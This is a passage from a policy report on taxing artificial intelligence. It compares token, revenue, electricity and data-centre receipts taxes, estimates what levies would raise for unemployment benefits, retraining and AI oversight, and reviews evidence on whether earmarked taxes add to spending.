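| Fixed tax | $20 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Fixed tax as a share of the price | 2% | 20% | 200% |
| 2% tax | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The two taxes start out the same, but after two years the fixed tax is twice the cost of the AI. Few customers would keep buying at that price, so the government wouldn't collect the $2,000 either. Congress could keep cutting the fixed tax as prices fell, but it would then work like a percentage tax that adjusts more slowly.

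Friedman claimed that prices had fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that rate, the fixed tax would reach 400% of the price after one year. His figure probably overstates what happened to customers' bills, since The AI Daily Brief also reported in May 2026 that token prices were rising. The percentage tax would take 2% of the price whether prices rose or fell, while the fixed tax would shrink to 0.2% of the price if prices rose tenfold.

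A fixed charge per token would raise the price of cheap, small models by a much larger percentage than that of expensive, large ones. A tax of 20 cents per million tokens would triple the price of a small model that costs 10 cents per million, but add less than 1% to the price of a large one that costs $25. This would give businesses a reason to use a large model for simple jobs that a small one can do.

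Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on operations because they consider tokens a steadier measure of the work AI takes over from people. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the model's developer finds a way to produce the same tokens with half as many operations. A tax on operations would fall by half, although the AI does as much work as before. A fixed charge per token would stay the same. But the tax Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to its customers.

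A percentage tax has to be calculated from a price. Some AI companies charge by the token, but when a company includes AI in a monthly subscription, gives it away or uses it internally, somebody has to estimate what the tokens are worth.

### AI revenue and the "higher of two" rule

Revenue is the most familiar of the four bases. Companies already report their sales, accountants check the figures, and business customers have their own copies of the invoices. It is harder to decide which sales count as AI. If an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller can attribute $15 of the price to the assistant, or $1.

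Casar's H.R. 10044, in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with this by charging 2% of the fair market value of the tokens processed or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher. Those are the starting rates.

In an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, Casar told The New York Times that the rule would stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token".

If a company sells its tokens openly at market value, its AI revenue equals the value of its tokens, and the 3% revenue calculation always gives the higher tax. The token calculation gives the higher tax only when the company's recorded AI revenue falls below two thirds of its tokens' market value. The table shows what would happen to a company that starts with $100 million in AI revenue and tokens worth $100 million.

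| What the company does | Token value | Recorded AI revenue | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells its tokens openly | $100m | $100m | $2m | $3m | $3m |
| Redefines tokens and claims they are worth half as much | $50m | $100m | $1m | $3m | $3m |
| Sells to an affiliate for $20m | $100m | $20m | $2m | $0.6m | $2m |
| Bundles AI into software and attributes $10m to it | $100m | $10m | $2m | $0.3m | $2m |
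| Bundles it and undervalues the tokens as well | $40m | $10m | $0.8m | $0.3m | $0.8m |

Redefining tokens saves the company nothing, because the revenue calculation doesn't use them. Selling cheaply to an affiliate or bundling saves at most a third of the tax, provided the tax office values the tokens correctly. The figure in the affiliate row applies only if the Treasury accepts the $20 million price. If it insisted on the market price, the company would owe the full $3 million.

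The rule is weakest in the last row. A company that sells the same model separately can't easily claim that its tokens are worth less inside a bundle, but if a company builds a special model and sells it only as part of other software, the tax office has no price to compare. The rule works much better than either calculation alone, but it still depends on somebody finding a fair price.

### Data-centre electricity

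Electricity is the easiest tax base to measure. Salinas's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would tax any facility that mainly contains computing equipment and can draw more than 1 megawatt. It would cover electricity from the grid and from the operator's own generators, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases. Suppliers already meter grid electricity, but inspectors would have to check the operator's own meter for the electricity it generates. Warner's separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would make operators report their electricity and water use.

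An electricity meter can't show what the electricity was used for. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the electricity used to produce search engine results counts as AI use, since those results may also help produce data for training AI models. Salinas would avoid the question by taxing all the electricity a data centre uses, including for storing photographs and processing card payments. Fitzpatrick (2025), in *Data Center Energy Impacts and State Responses*, cites a federal estimate that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a tax on that amount would raise $1.76 billion. Leddy reports that Salinas expects to raise the same amount each year, so Salinas's estimate covers far more than AI.

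Operators would find it hard to hide heavy electricity use. Splitting a 100-megawatt data centre into a hundred smaller ones would cost far more than the tax. They could lower their tax by buying more efficient chips or better cooling, but that would reduce their electricity use, which Salinas might welcome. The greater risk is that they build elsewhere. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may look for places with the lowest taxes, including other countries. They also report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A state tax like Virginia's is easier to avoid than a federal one because companies can build in a nearby state.

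Which part of the electricity bill is taxed also affects what companies do. Faivre and Cen point out that taxing consumption encourages data centres to use less electricity, while taxing the capacity they reserve encourages steadier demand, which helps suppliers plan. Neither consumption nor reserved capacity measures how many jobs the AI replaces.

### Auditing token counts

Irwin and colleagues, who are engineers at Oxford, designed a way to check an AI company's token counts. The tax is a percentage added to the price of tokens when the company sells them. It covers sales to final consumers but not to other businesses, and it exempts AI companies with low revenue. The cloud company that runs the model checks what the AI company owes and reports it to the government:

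1. The cloud company compares the AI company's reported token count with its own logs. Irwin and colleagues call this a black-box audit, because the checker doesn't see how the model works inside.
2. If that fails, the cloud company uses a standard figure based on the average number of tokens for that type of model and language.
3. If the standard figure fails too, outside auditors examine how the model generated its tokens. This is a white-box audit.

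Norway taxes oil in a way similar to the second step, setting official prices so a company can't lower its tax by selling oil cheaply to an affiliate. But oil of a given grade has a market price, whereas a model may use 100 tokens for one request and 100,000 for the next.

Because the number of tokens per request varies, companies could underreport their use without falling below the standard. Suppose the standard is 2,000 tokens a request and a company handles a million requests. If it reports 500 million tokens, the tax office can charge it for 2 billion. But a company that used 5 billion could report 2 billion and avoid tax on the other 3 billion. The standard would also need constant revision as models changed.

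Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the first two steps. A company can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the lowest count. It can also claim that a cheaper model did the work. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, which are working notes that customers never see and outside auditors may not see either. For now, every serious dispute would require a white-box audit, in which the company shares trade secrets with outsiders.

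The cloud company also has a conflict of interest, because the AI company is its customer. Sometimes they are the same company. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to that company, but it would then be checking itself.

Much of this may be unnecessary for ordinary sales. The tax is a percentage of the price, so a tax office could check the company's reported sales against its card payments and bank records without knowing the number of tokens. Token audits would be most useful for bundled and internal use, where no price exists.

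### Foreign AI companies

A country can tax companies based there or sales to customers there. This choice matters when the country's businesses use AI owned abroad. In the computer model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), these businesses pay the foreign owner a licence fee, and most of the lasting profit from AI leaves the country through that fee.

In the model, taxes on company profits, robots, compute and tokens mostly fail to capture this money. The robots are in the country, but some of the servers and all of the rights to the AI are abroad. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country captures it, as does a withholding tax, which takes a share of the licence fee as it crosses the border. When the AI's owners live in the country, the profit stays there, and Wossnig is then concerned with how evenly people share it.

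The result comes more from where a government charges the tax than from the choice to tax tokens. A 3% tax on the value of tokens sold to British customers collects the same amount as a 3% tax on the revenue from those sales. Irwin and colleagues would charge their token tax where the customer is, so it should reach much of the money that Wossnig's token tax misses.

The model treats all companies as a single business sector, so it can't test whether an AI company would redefine its tokens, bundle its products or sell through an affiliate. It also can't predict the foreign owner's profit, because Wossnig set that figure in advance. The profit is about an eighth of the country's output in most runs, and rises to a quarter or nearly half in versions where it grows with automation. Wossnig presents the results as comparisons that depend on such assumptions, not as forecasts.

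For the United States, the more immediate worry is that customers will leave American AI companies. If a 3% tax covers only domestic sellers, a business that spends $1 million a year on American AI can save up to $30,000 by buying from abroad. That is a small saving for the work of testing a new model, rewriting software and sending data overseas. At 10% the saving would be up to $100,000, and more businesses would switch. Casar's rate rises with unemployment, so if his tax missed foreign sellers, customers would have the most reason to leave when the jobs programme most needed money.

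Taxing foreign sellers in the same way removes this advantage. If a seller has no office in the country, the government can collect the tax from its business customers. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) includes a version of this for data centres in space, requiring American customers to withhold tax from their payments if an operator claimed that its orbiting data centre was foreign. It leaves the much more common case of data centres in other countries for later. Leddy reported the Tax Foundation's warning that the Wyden and Warner plans don't reach investment outside the United States and could drive data centres overseas.

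Smaller countries also have to consider retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenue of its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce a token tax together, because a large market such as the European Union is harder to threaten.

### Downloaded models

A business can also avoid buying tokens by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The model only has to be good enough for the job, even if it is worse than the best one on sale.

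A low tax alone wouldn't persuade many businesses to run their own models instead of buying tokens, because they would have to buy or rent chips and hire people to operate them. A business that spends $10 million a year on AI would save $300,000 by avoiding a 3% tax, so the tax would change its decision only if running its own model cost almost the same as buying tokens. This is more likely for large companies than small ones, so a tax on token sales could fall hardest on the businesses least able to avoid it.

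Casar's bill covers a company's use of its own model only when that use reduces workforce costs, which would be hard to prove. An insurer could install a model to process claims, stop replacing employees who leave, and attribute the smaller staff to slow sales. The rule would also treat similar uses differently. A hospital that buys AI to write up doctors' notes may pay the tax through higher prices, while a hospital that runs its own model for the same job owes nothing if it doesn't cut staff costs.

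Finding a price would be easier, because other companies sell access to many of the same open-weight models and a tax office could use their prices to value the tokens. It would still have to count the tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that reports how a company uses them. A register would show who owned the chips, but many of them could be used for other work, such as weather forecasting. The tax office would learn more by monitoring each chip, but companies would reasonably object.

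An electricity tax avoids most of this trouble. It covers downloaded models running in any large American data centre, and nobody has to know which model is running. A business with a few servers in an office would escape Salinas's tax, since the 1-megawatt threshold is enough power for several hundred AI chips, but it probably wouldn't have owed much.

### A company's own use of AI

AI companies use their own models to write software and do research, and companies such as Google put them into products that customers don't pay for directly. This use may be worth billions of dollars without producing any separate revenue. H.R. 10044 counts tokens "processed", which could include a company's own use, but Rep. Greg Casar's office describes the tax base as the tokens companies sell. The Treasury would have to decide in its rules whether a company's own use is taxed.

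Wyden's staff have a more detailed answer for their tax on data centres' receipts. They would calculate a minimum from a data centre's annual costs and tax the operator on that amount or its actual receipts, whichever was higher. Suppose the year's share of the cost of buildings and equipment is $300 million, and rent, wages and electricity cost another $100 million. With a 20% markup for profit, the minimum would be $480 million. A company that used the whole data centre itself would have no receipts but would still owe $14.4 million at a 3% rate.

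The minimum would apply to the largest operators, perhaps those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also apply to any data centre that sold more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Without the second rule, a technology company could avoid the tax by having a smaller business run its data centres for a very low fee. The staff would also cover large companies that controlled a data centre through loans or guarantees without owning it.

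This is the best current way to tax internal use, which produces no sales invoices, because the company still has invoices for its costs. Some companies would still pay less tax by keeping the work in-house. If the data centre could have sold its services for $600 million, the tax on those sales would have been $18 million, so using the services internally saves $3.6 million. A higher markup would reduce that saving but would overcharge data centres that earn less.

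## What a levy would raise and what its purposes would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in about $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Each percentage point of tax on that revenue would raise about $1 billion a year if sales didn't change. Both companies have grown since then, and they count their sales differently.

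### How much revenue there is to tax

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic calculates it by multiplying its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12. Because the company is growing so fast, its run rate is well above what it has actually earned. A 3% tax on the $28.5 billion in revenue it recorded over the six months to September would have raised $855 million. The same tax on half a year of revenue at the October run rate would have raised $1.2 billion.

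OpenAI's annualized revenue depends on how it counts sales through cloud companies. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion, or $70 billion if OpenAI used Anthropic's method. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the whole $100 and treat the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. If the cloud company kept $30, a 3% revenue tax would cost Anthropic $3 and OpenAI $2.10 on identical sales. Congress could avoid this difference by taxing what the customer pays.

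The two companies' revenue, counted the same way, is about $150 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cited an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that revenue from all generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year. The AI Daily Brief gave Exponential View's figure as $175 billion, after removing sales counted by more than one company.

These are worldwide sales. If the United States taxed only sales to American customers, and those sales were half the total, the tax would raise half as much as calculated below.

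### What each rate would raise

A tax would also reduce sales, though nobody knows by how much. A summary of Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* says that customers use 12% to 18% more AI when token prices fall by 10%. If a 10% price increase cuts use by the higher figure, and AI companies pass the whole tax on to customers, a 10% tax would reduce sales by 18%, from $150 billion to $123 billion, and raise $12.3 billion.

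| Tax rate | Two companies, sales unchanged | Assumed fall in sales | Two companies, after the fall | Whole market at $200 billion, sales unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $150 million | 0.18% | $150 million | $200 million |
| 3% | $4.5 billion | 5.4% | $4.3 billion | $6 billion |
| 10% | $15 billion | 18% | $12.3 billion | $20 billion |

The true fall may be smaller, because models improved while prices dropped, so some of the extra use probably came from better models. But a tax that missed foreign sellers could drive away more customers than the number assumed in the table.

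If each increase in the rate kept reducing sales at the same pace, the tax would raise at most $21 billion, at a rate of about 28%, when sales would have halved. That rate is far outside the range of price changes behind the estimate, so the exact peak means little. But the calculation illustrates the conflict Gordon and Patel described between slowing AI and raising money.

### Benefits for one million and five million people

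The average American on unemployment insurance received $492.33 a week in the year to July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Twenty-six weeks at that rate cost about $12,800 a person:

- one million people would cost $12.8 billion;
- five million people would cost $64 billion.

A 3% tax on the two companies would therefore support about 350,000 people. A 10% tax would support 1.17 million if sales didn't change and about 960,000 if they fell as in the table. Supporting five million would take $640 billion in AI revenue at a 10% tax, or $2.1 trillion at 3%.

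Five million is also far short of the Depression-scale unemployment that Casar wants to prepare for. At the Depression's peak, about a quarter of workers had no job. That share of today's workforce would be more than 40 million people, and 26 weeks of benefits for 40 million would cost $512 billion.

Most people claim for fewer than 26 weeks. The average is about 16, which would reduce the cost to $7.8 billion per million people. But more than a third of claimants already use up their benefits before finding work, and people whose occupation is shrinking would probably need benefits for longer than most.

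The United States already paid $34.4 billion in regular unemployment insurance benefits to 5.3 million people in 2025, and the U.S. Department of Labor projected $41.5 billion across all programmes for fiscal year 2026. Employers pay for most of this through earmarked payroll taxes, which the Peter G. Peterson Foundation put at $40 billion for the states and $8 billion for the federal government in fiscal year 2024. A 3% AI levy would add less than a tenth to that tax revenue.

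A levy would help more people if those taxes kept paying for ordinary benefits and the levy only topped them up. For a worker guaranteed $750 a week under Kelly's bill who would otherwise receive the average benefit, the top-up would be about $258 a week, or $6,700 over 26 weeks. A 10% tax could then help about two million people. The states would still have to pay all of them ordinary benefits, and a sudden rise in claims could drain the states' accounts.

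### Retraining and public jobs

Retraining costs much less, mainly because the government does little of it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act* (2026) lists about $1.4 billion for workers who have lost their jobs, $876 million for other adults and $948 million for young people. A 3% levy spent entirely on these programmes would more than double their $3.2 billion budget.

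Under Casar's 20% limit, training would get up to $900 million of the $4.5 billion, enough to increase the money for laid-off workers by nearly two thirds. The other $3.6 billion would go mainly to public jobs. If each job cost $60,000 a year, including health coverage and administration, $3.6 billion would pay for 60,000 jobs. A million would cost $60 billion a year.

### Would a bigger AI industry close the gap?

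AI companies' sales would probably be much higher if AI ever replaced five million people, and Casar's tax rate would rise too. But the extra sales wouldn't necessarily bring in enough tax.

The business in the earlier example replaces an employee on $60,000 with AI services costing $20,000 a year. A 3% tax on those services raises $600 a year, while 26 weeks of benefits for the employee cost $12,800. The tax would take 21 years to cover the benefits at 3%, and more than six years at 10%. To cover them in the first year, the rate would have to be 64%. These figures are the same whether AI replaces a thousand people or five million.

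Most of the money would have to come from taxing AI uses that don't replace workers. At a 3% rate, customers would need to spend about $20 on those uses for every $1 they spent on replacing workers, and at 10%, about $5.40. Spending could reach those ratios.

The payments also come at different times. A worker needs the benefit once, soon after the layoff, but the employer may go on buying AI for years. This is a good argument for Weinberg's plan to start collecting early.

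### Oversight costs far less

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, or about $86 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. A 0.1% tax on the two companies would raise 1.7 times that budget, and a 3% tax would raise about 50 times that budget.

Suppose the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, had the same budget as the British institute, and New York's oversight office cost $10 million, as in the earlier example. The three bodies together would cost $182 million. A 0.1% tax on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise slightly less than that, but a rate of about 0.12% would cover it.

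The British institute's budget doesn't include its priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. A new agency might have to rent its computing, and it would need more staff to inspect every large developer closely. But even an agency ten times as expensive as the British one would need a levy rate of less than 0.6%.

A small rate works this well only for a country that can tax a large share of the world's AI sales. If British customers accounted for 5% of the two companies' revenue, a 0.1% tax in Britain would raise $7.5 million, less than a tenth of what the institute costs. Britain would need a rate of more than 1% to cover that cost.

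### Safety research

Total spending on AI safety research is hard to measure, because developers do much of it themselves and it overlaps with ordinary product work. One public fund that gives a sense of scale is the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. It had more than £27 million (about $35 million) by the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That amount is for the whole fund, not for each year.

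A 0.1% tax would cover an institute like Britain's and leave $64 million, enough to create a fund of nearly twice that size every year. A 1% tax would raise about $1.5 billion a year. Even a 10% tax would raise only a twentieth of the $300 billion a year that Jones's model could justify.

The next table gives the rate at which a tax on the two companies' $150 billion would cover the cost of each purpose. The last column assumes that sales fall by 1.8% for each percentage point of tax.

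| Purpose | Cost | Rate if sales are unchanged | Rate if sales fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research fund like the Alignment Project, every year | $35 million | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| A testing institute like Britain's | $86 million | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Doubling federal retraining money | $3.2 billion | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 26 weeks of benefits for one million people | $12.8 billion | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| 26 weeks of benefits for five million people | $64 billion | 43% | No rate raises enough |

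Supporting five million people would cost more than 700 times as much as the testing institute. A legislature that put both purposes in one fund would have to set each one's share carefully. With a 3% levy, 5% of the revenue, or $225 million, would be more than twice the institute's budget, while the remaining 95% would support only about a third of a million people.

### Warner's and Wyden's plans

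Warner has two bills that would raise money from AI data centres by taking away bonus depreciation. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimated for the Tax Foundation that one of them, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. Allowing for slightly slower economic growth, they put the total at $18.2 billion.

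Almost all the money would come in the first five years, because the bill mostly changes when companies pay. Suppose a company buys $100 million of equipment and pays tax at 21%. If it deducts the full cost immediately, it saves $21 million in tax that year. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $4.2 million a year. The government then collects $16.8 million more in the first year and $4.2 million less in each of the next four, so its only gain is getting the money sooner.

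In the main estimate, the bill raises $6.9 billion in 2027 but loses $1.1 billion in 2036. The ten-year total could range from $17.5 billion to about $46.6 billion, depending on how much companies invest, how many data centres do enough AI work to be covered, and how many avoid coverage by meeting a green-building standard.

Unlike that bill, Warner's other one, the National Workforce Transition Fund Act, would reserve the money for workers. It would deny bonus depreciation for five years and transfer the revenue to a fund for training and for keeping workers in their jobs, according to his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future*. If it raised similar amounts, the fund would initially receive more than $6 billion a year, more than a 3% tax on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise. But companies would claim the postponed deductions later, and the general fund would bear the lost revenue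 unless Congress charged it to the workers' fund.

Lautz and colleagues gave no estimate for Wyden's tax on data centres' receipts, because he has said only that the rate would be in the "low single digits". It could raise much more than a tax on AI models. Ehsan reports that Amazon's cloud business alone took in $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that level, a 3% tax on all of its revenue would raise $5.5 billion a year, though some of Amazon's data centres are abroad and Wyden would exempt some kinds of computing.

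### Federal revenue without an AI tax

AI could change revenue from existing taxes by far more than any of these levies would raise. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimated that rapid AI growth could increase federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, or 3.3%. The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their 2026 share of national income, because the government taxes wages more heavily than capital income. TaxProf Blog reprinted their main findings in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*.

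In Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), Iselin said the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table" unless it changed how it taxed capital. A 3% AI levy would need $7.2 trillion in sales to raise another $216 billion.

Axios cautioned against relying on such estimates, and other estimates suggest the opposite. Bloomberg Government cited a worst case from the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on the economic effects of AI, in which job losses cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15%. For the US federal government, that would be a loss of roughly $1 trillion a year. A 10% levy on $150 billion of sales would raise $15 billion, or 1.5% of that loss.

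Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, warned that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion", in which people believe it has solved a problem that only broader taxes on capital income can fix. They were referring to both the national debt and lost jobs. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. A study they cited, by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, found that AI would reduce the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. Even with the larger reduction, debt would reach about 126% of GDP.

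A 10% levy raising $15 billion a year would amount to about 0.05% of GDP. If the government spent all of it on new programmes, as most supporters of earmarking intend, it wouldn't reduce the national debt. The warning is therefore a good reason not to present a levy as the answer to mass unemployment or the debt. It is a much weaker objection to a 0.06% charge to fund a testing institute, which needs only $86 million a year.

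## Whether earmarked money adds to spending

A 3% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $4.5 billion, but it might not provide that much extra help. If the law earmarked the money for retraining, Congress could spend all of it there and cut the retraining budget's ordinary funding by the same amount. Trainees would get nothing extra, and the levy would in effect pay for whatever Congress did with the freed money. Stewart, Berlin and Gale warned in *Could Earmarking Taxes Help Reduce the Federal Deficit?* that lawmakers can do this with earmarked revenue in general. Economists call the problem fungibility, because a dollar from one tax can replace a dollar from another.

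### A simple model of fungibility

Imagine a government that decides how much each purpose should get in total and doesn't care which tax the money came from. It currently spends *S* on a purpose. A new levy brings in *E*, and the law reserves all of it for that purpose. Without the earmark, the government would have spent some share *m* of the new revenue on the purpose and the rest on other things, for a total of *S* + *mE*. With the earmark, it has to spend at least *E*. Total spending on the purpose, *T*, is whichever is larger:

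*T* = max(*E*, *S* + *mE*)

The additional spending is therefore the larger of *E* − *S* and *mE*. The table shows this amount for two invented cases in which the government would choose to spend 5 cents of any extra dollar on the earmarked purpose.

| | Retraining | Testing AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Spending before the levy | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Earmarked revenue | $3 billion | $300 million |
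| Total the government would choose without the earmark | $10.15 billion | $35 million |
| Total with the earmark | $10.15 billion | $300 million |
| Additional spending | $150 million | $280 million |
| Additional share of the earmarked revenue | 5% | 93% |

The government spends the whole $3 billion on retraining but cuts its ordinary contribution from $10 billion to $7.15 billion. An auditor who followed the levy money would find nothing wrong. The testing body gets only $20 million of ordinary money that could be cut, so at least $280 million of its levy money must be additional spending.

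In this model, an earmark can't both make no difference to a budget and restrict the legislators who set it, though critics often make both complaints about earmarking. The government can undo the retraining earmark completely, so it neither helps trainees nor restricts the budget. The testing earmark adds a lot of money, but it also prevents the government from spending less than $300 million, even if the testing body needs only $100 million.

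The 93% also depends on the assumption that the testing body would otherwise have stayed small. If the government would have raised the body's budget to $150 million within five years anyway, only half of the $300 million would be additional by then. Governments may spend more on AI oversight as the technology becomes more powerful, even without the earmarked money.

### The flypaper effect

In practice, governments pay some attention to what a tax is for. Economists first noticed this with grants from central to local governments, which raised spending by more than theory predicted. They call this the flypaper effect, because the money tends to stick where it lands. In *The Flypaper Effect*, Inman (2008) defines it as when a dollar of grants raises public spending by more than a dollar of extra income for the public does.

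*Dedicating Tax Revenue* (Crowley and Hoffer, 2012) reports that most earlier estimates for grants fall between 30 and 70 cents of extra spending per dollar, with a median of about 45 cents. There are several plausible reasons why spending rises. A governor who cuts the school budget soon after introducing a school tax has to explain the cut to parents. Agencies defend their existing budgets, and legislators usually start from last year's figures instead of from scratch.

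Grants are only a rough guide to earmarked taxes, because a government that gives a grant may check how the recipient spends it, whereas a legislature that earmarks its own tax mostly has to check itself.

### Earmarked taxes in US states

The research office of the Minnesota House of Representatives concluded that studies had found no clear effect of earmarks on spending. The results vary widely, partly because researchers have studied different taxes and made different comparisons.

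*The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures* (Dye and McGuire, 1992) examined total spending and spending on schools, highways and aid to local governments in US states from 1984 to 1988. An extra earmarked dollar either left spending unchanged or raised it by much less than a dollar. For highways, the increase was 19 cents, according to Afonso (2012).

Earmarking lottery money for schools has done more to raise spending. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) followed states with lotteries over time. Of the 38 lottery states, 16 reserved the profits for primary and secondary schools. The study found that each earmarked dollar raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents.

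Some of that increase would have happened without an earmark, because states spend part of any extra revenue on schools. Crowley and Hoffer estimate that part at about 30 cents of each dollar that isn't earmarked. If an earmarked dollar adds 60 cents, the earmark accounts for about half of the increase. Novarro (2002) measured this difference directly in *Does Earmarking Matter?* and found that a dollar of lottery profits earmarked for schools raised school spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar with no earmark, and by 60 cents more than a dollar earmarked for something else.

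The simple model can't explain those 36 cents. In California, for example, the lottery supplies only about 1% of school funding, according to the California Department of Education's *Lottery* page. The state could offset the earmark by trimming its ordinary school budget by 1%, and hardly anyone would notice. Novarro's result is good evidence that earmarks influence legislators even when legislators could easily get around them.

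Afonso listed three other lottery studies, from 1988 to 1997, in which school funding fell, at least compared with other spending. A later study of Georgia found that lottery money did add to education spending, and attributed this partly to a rule that the money must expand the state's educational programmes.

An earmark can also raise total spending while leaving some of the people it was meant to help worse off. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* describes research in which lottery earmarks for higher education were associated with a 5% rise in state funding for higher education and a 135% rise in scholarships for students with good grades. But scholarships based on financial need fell by about 12%.

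### Do earmarks mainly make government bigger?

Crowley and Hoffer reached the most pessimistic conclusion. They examined 15 combinations of a tax and a purpose, such as tobacco tax for schools, in 49 states in 1988, 1993 and 2005. For each combination, they estimated how an extra earmarked dollar changed spending on the purpose, spending on everything else and total spending. They controlled for income, federal grants, the age of the population and several other factors.

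Only four of the 15 earmarks Crowley and Hoffer studied clearly raised spending on their purpose. A dollar of sales tax reserved for education raised total state spending by 96 cents, but they couldn't distinguish its effect on education spending from zero. They concluded that politicians use popular causes to win support for taxes that in practice pay for government in general.

Several of the estimates are implausible. A dollar of alcohol tax reserved for schools appeared to raise school spending by more than $15, while a dollar of corporate income tax reserved for schools appeared to cut it by $1.83. These figures probably reflect other differences between the states that earmark these taxes and the states that don't, since the analysis adjusted for each state's region but not for lasting differences between individual states. Petrol taxes reserved for highways had no clear effect in one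 version of the analysis and added about $1.20 per dollar in another.

A study can also fail to detect an effect that exists. For the sales tax reserved for education, the best estimate was that each earmarked dollar raised education spending by 23 cents, with the usual margin of error running from a cut of 9 cents to an increase of 56 cents. That range overlaps with Evans and Zhang's estimate for lotteries.

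If Crowley and Hoffer are right, the public still gets something from an earmarked tax, because the state spends the money on other services. But this is unlikely to satisfy someone who supported a levy because it would pay for retraining.

### Local taxes for roads and transit

Some earmarked local taxes have raised spending on their purpose by more than they brought in. Afonso (2015), in *Leviathan or Flypaper*, studied local sales taxes reserved for transport in California, according to a later article by Afonso (2019). For every dollar the taxes raised, transport spending rose by $1.76 and other spending fell by 73 cents. Total spending therefore rose by $1.03, roughly the amount of the tax, and the rest of the increase in transport spending came from other services.

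An earlier version in Afonso's thesis covered 35 states from 1983 to 2004. A one-percentage-point increase in the transport tax was associated with almost $40 more transport spending per person. Afonso also mentioned a survey in which many more county commissioners said earmarked sales taxes were meant to replace general revenue than said they were meant to add to it. If those answers reflect what officials intended, transport spending rose even though many of them meant the tax to replace general revenue.

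The size of the earmark seems to matter, as the simple model predicts. Combs and Afonso (2025), in *Dollars, Desks, and Development*, studied a pool of sales tax revenue that North Carolina shares among local governments for schools, community colleges and economic development. The money mostly added to school spending, and larger transfers were more likely to raise spending than smaller ones. Stewart and colleagues describe how the Philippines reserved new revenue from alcohol and tobacco taxes for health care. Health revenue tripled between 2012 and 2016, and more people got health insurance. A government would find it much harder to offset an increase that large by cutting the rest of the health budget.

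### Voters who wanted more spending anyway

A county that votes for a road tax probably wanted better roads already, so comparing it with other counties makes earmarks look more effective than they are. In a hypothetical example, a county passes a $100 million road tax and its road spending rises by $90 million. Its voters were so unhappy with their roads that spending would have risen by $60 million without the tax, so the tax added only $30 million. Comparing it with a similar county that has no such tax, where road spending rose by $10 million, would wrongly suggest that the tax added $80 million.

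Knight (2002), in *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending*, tried to correct this error for federal highway grants. States whose voters care most about roads may lobby hardest for grants and also spend more of their own money on roads. Knight therefore looked at changes in grants that came from the political power of a state's members of Congress, such as the power that comes with seats on the transport committees. A senator who joins one of these committees may win the state more highway money, but this doesn't make its voters want more roads.

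In an ordinary comparison of data from 1983 to 1997, each grant dollar appeared to raise highway spending by about a dollar. After Knight's correction, the estimated increase fell to 12 cents. For years, Knight's result was one of the best-known pieces of evidence that governments offset the grants they receive by cutting their own spending.

Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, first reproduced Knight's result of almost no increase. But when they allowed for national events, such as recessions, that affected every state in the same year, the estimate rose to more than 50 cents. When they extended the data to 2018, it rose to more than $1.50.

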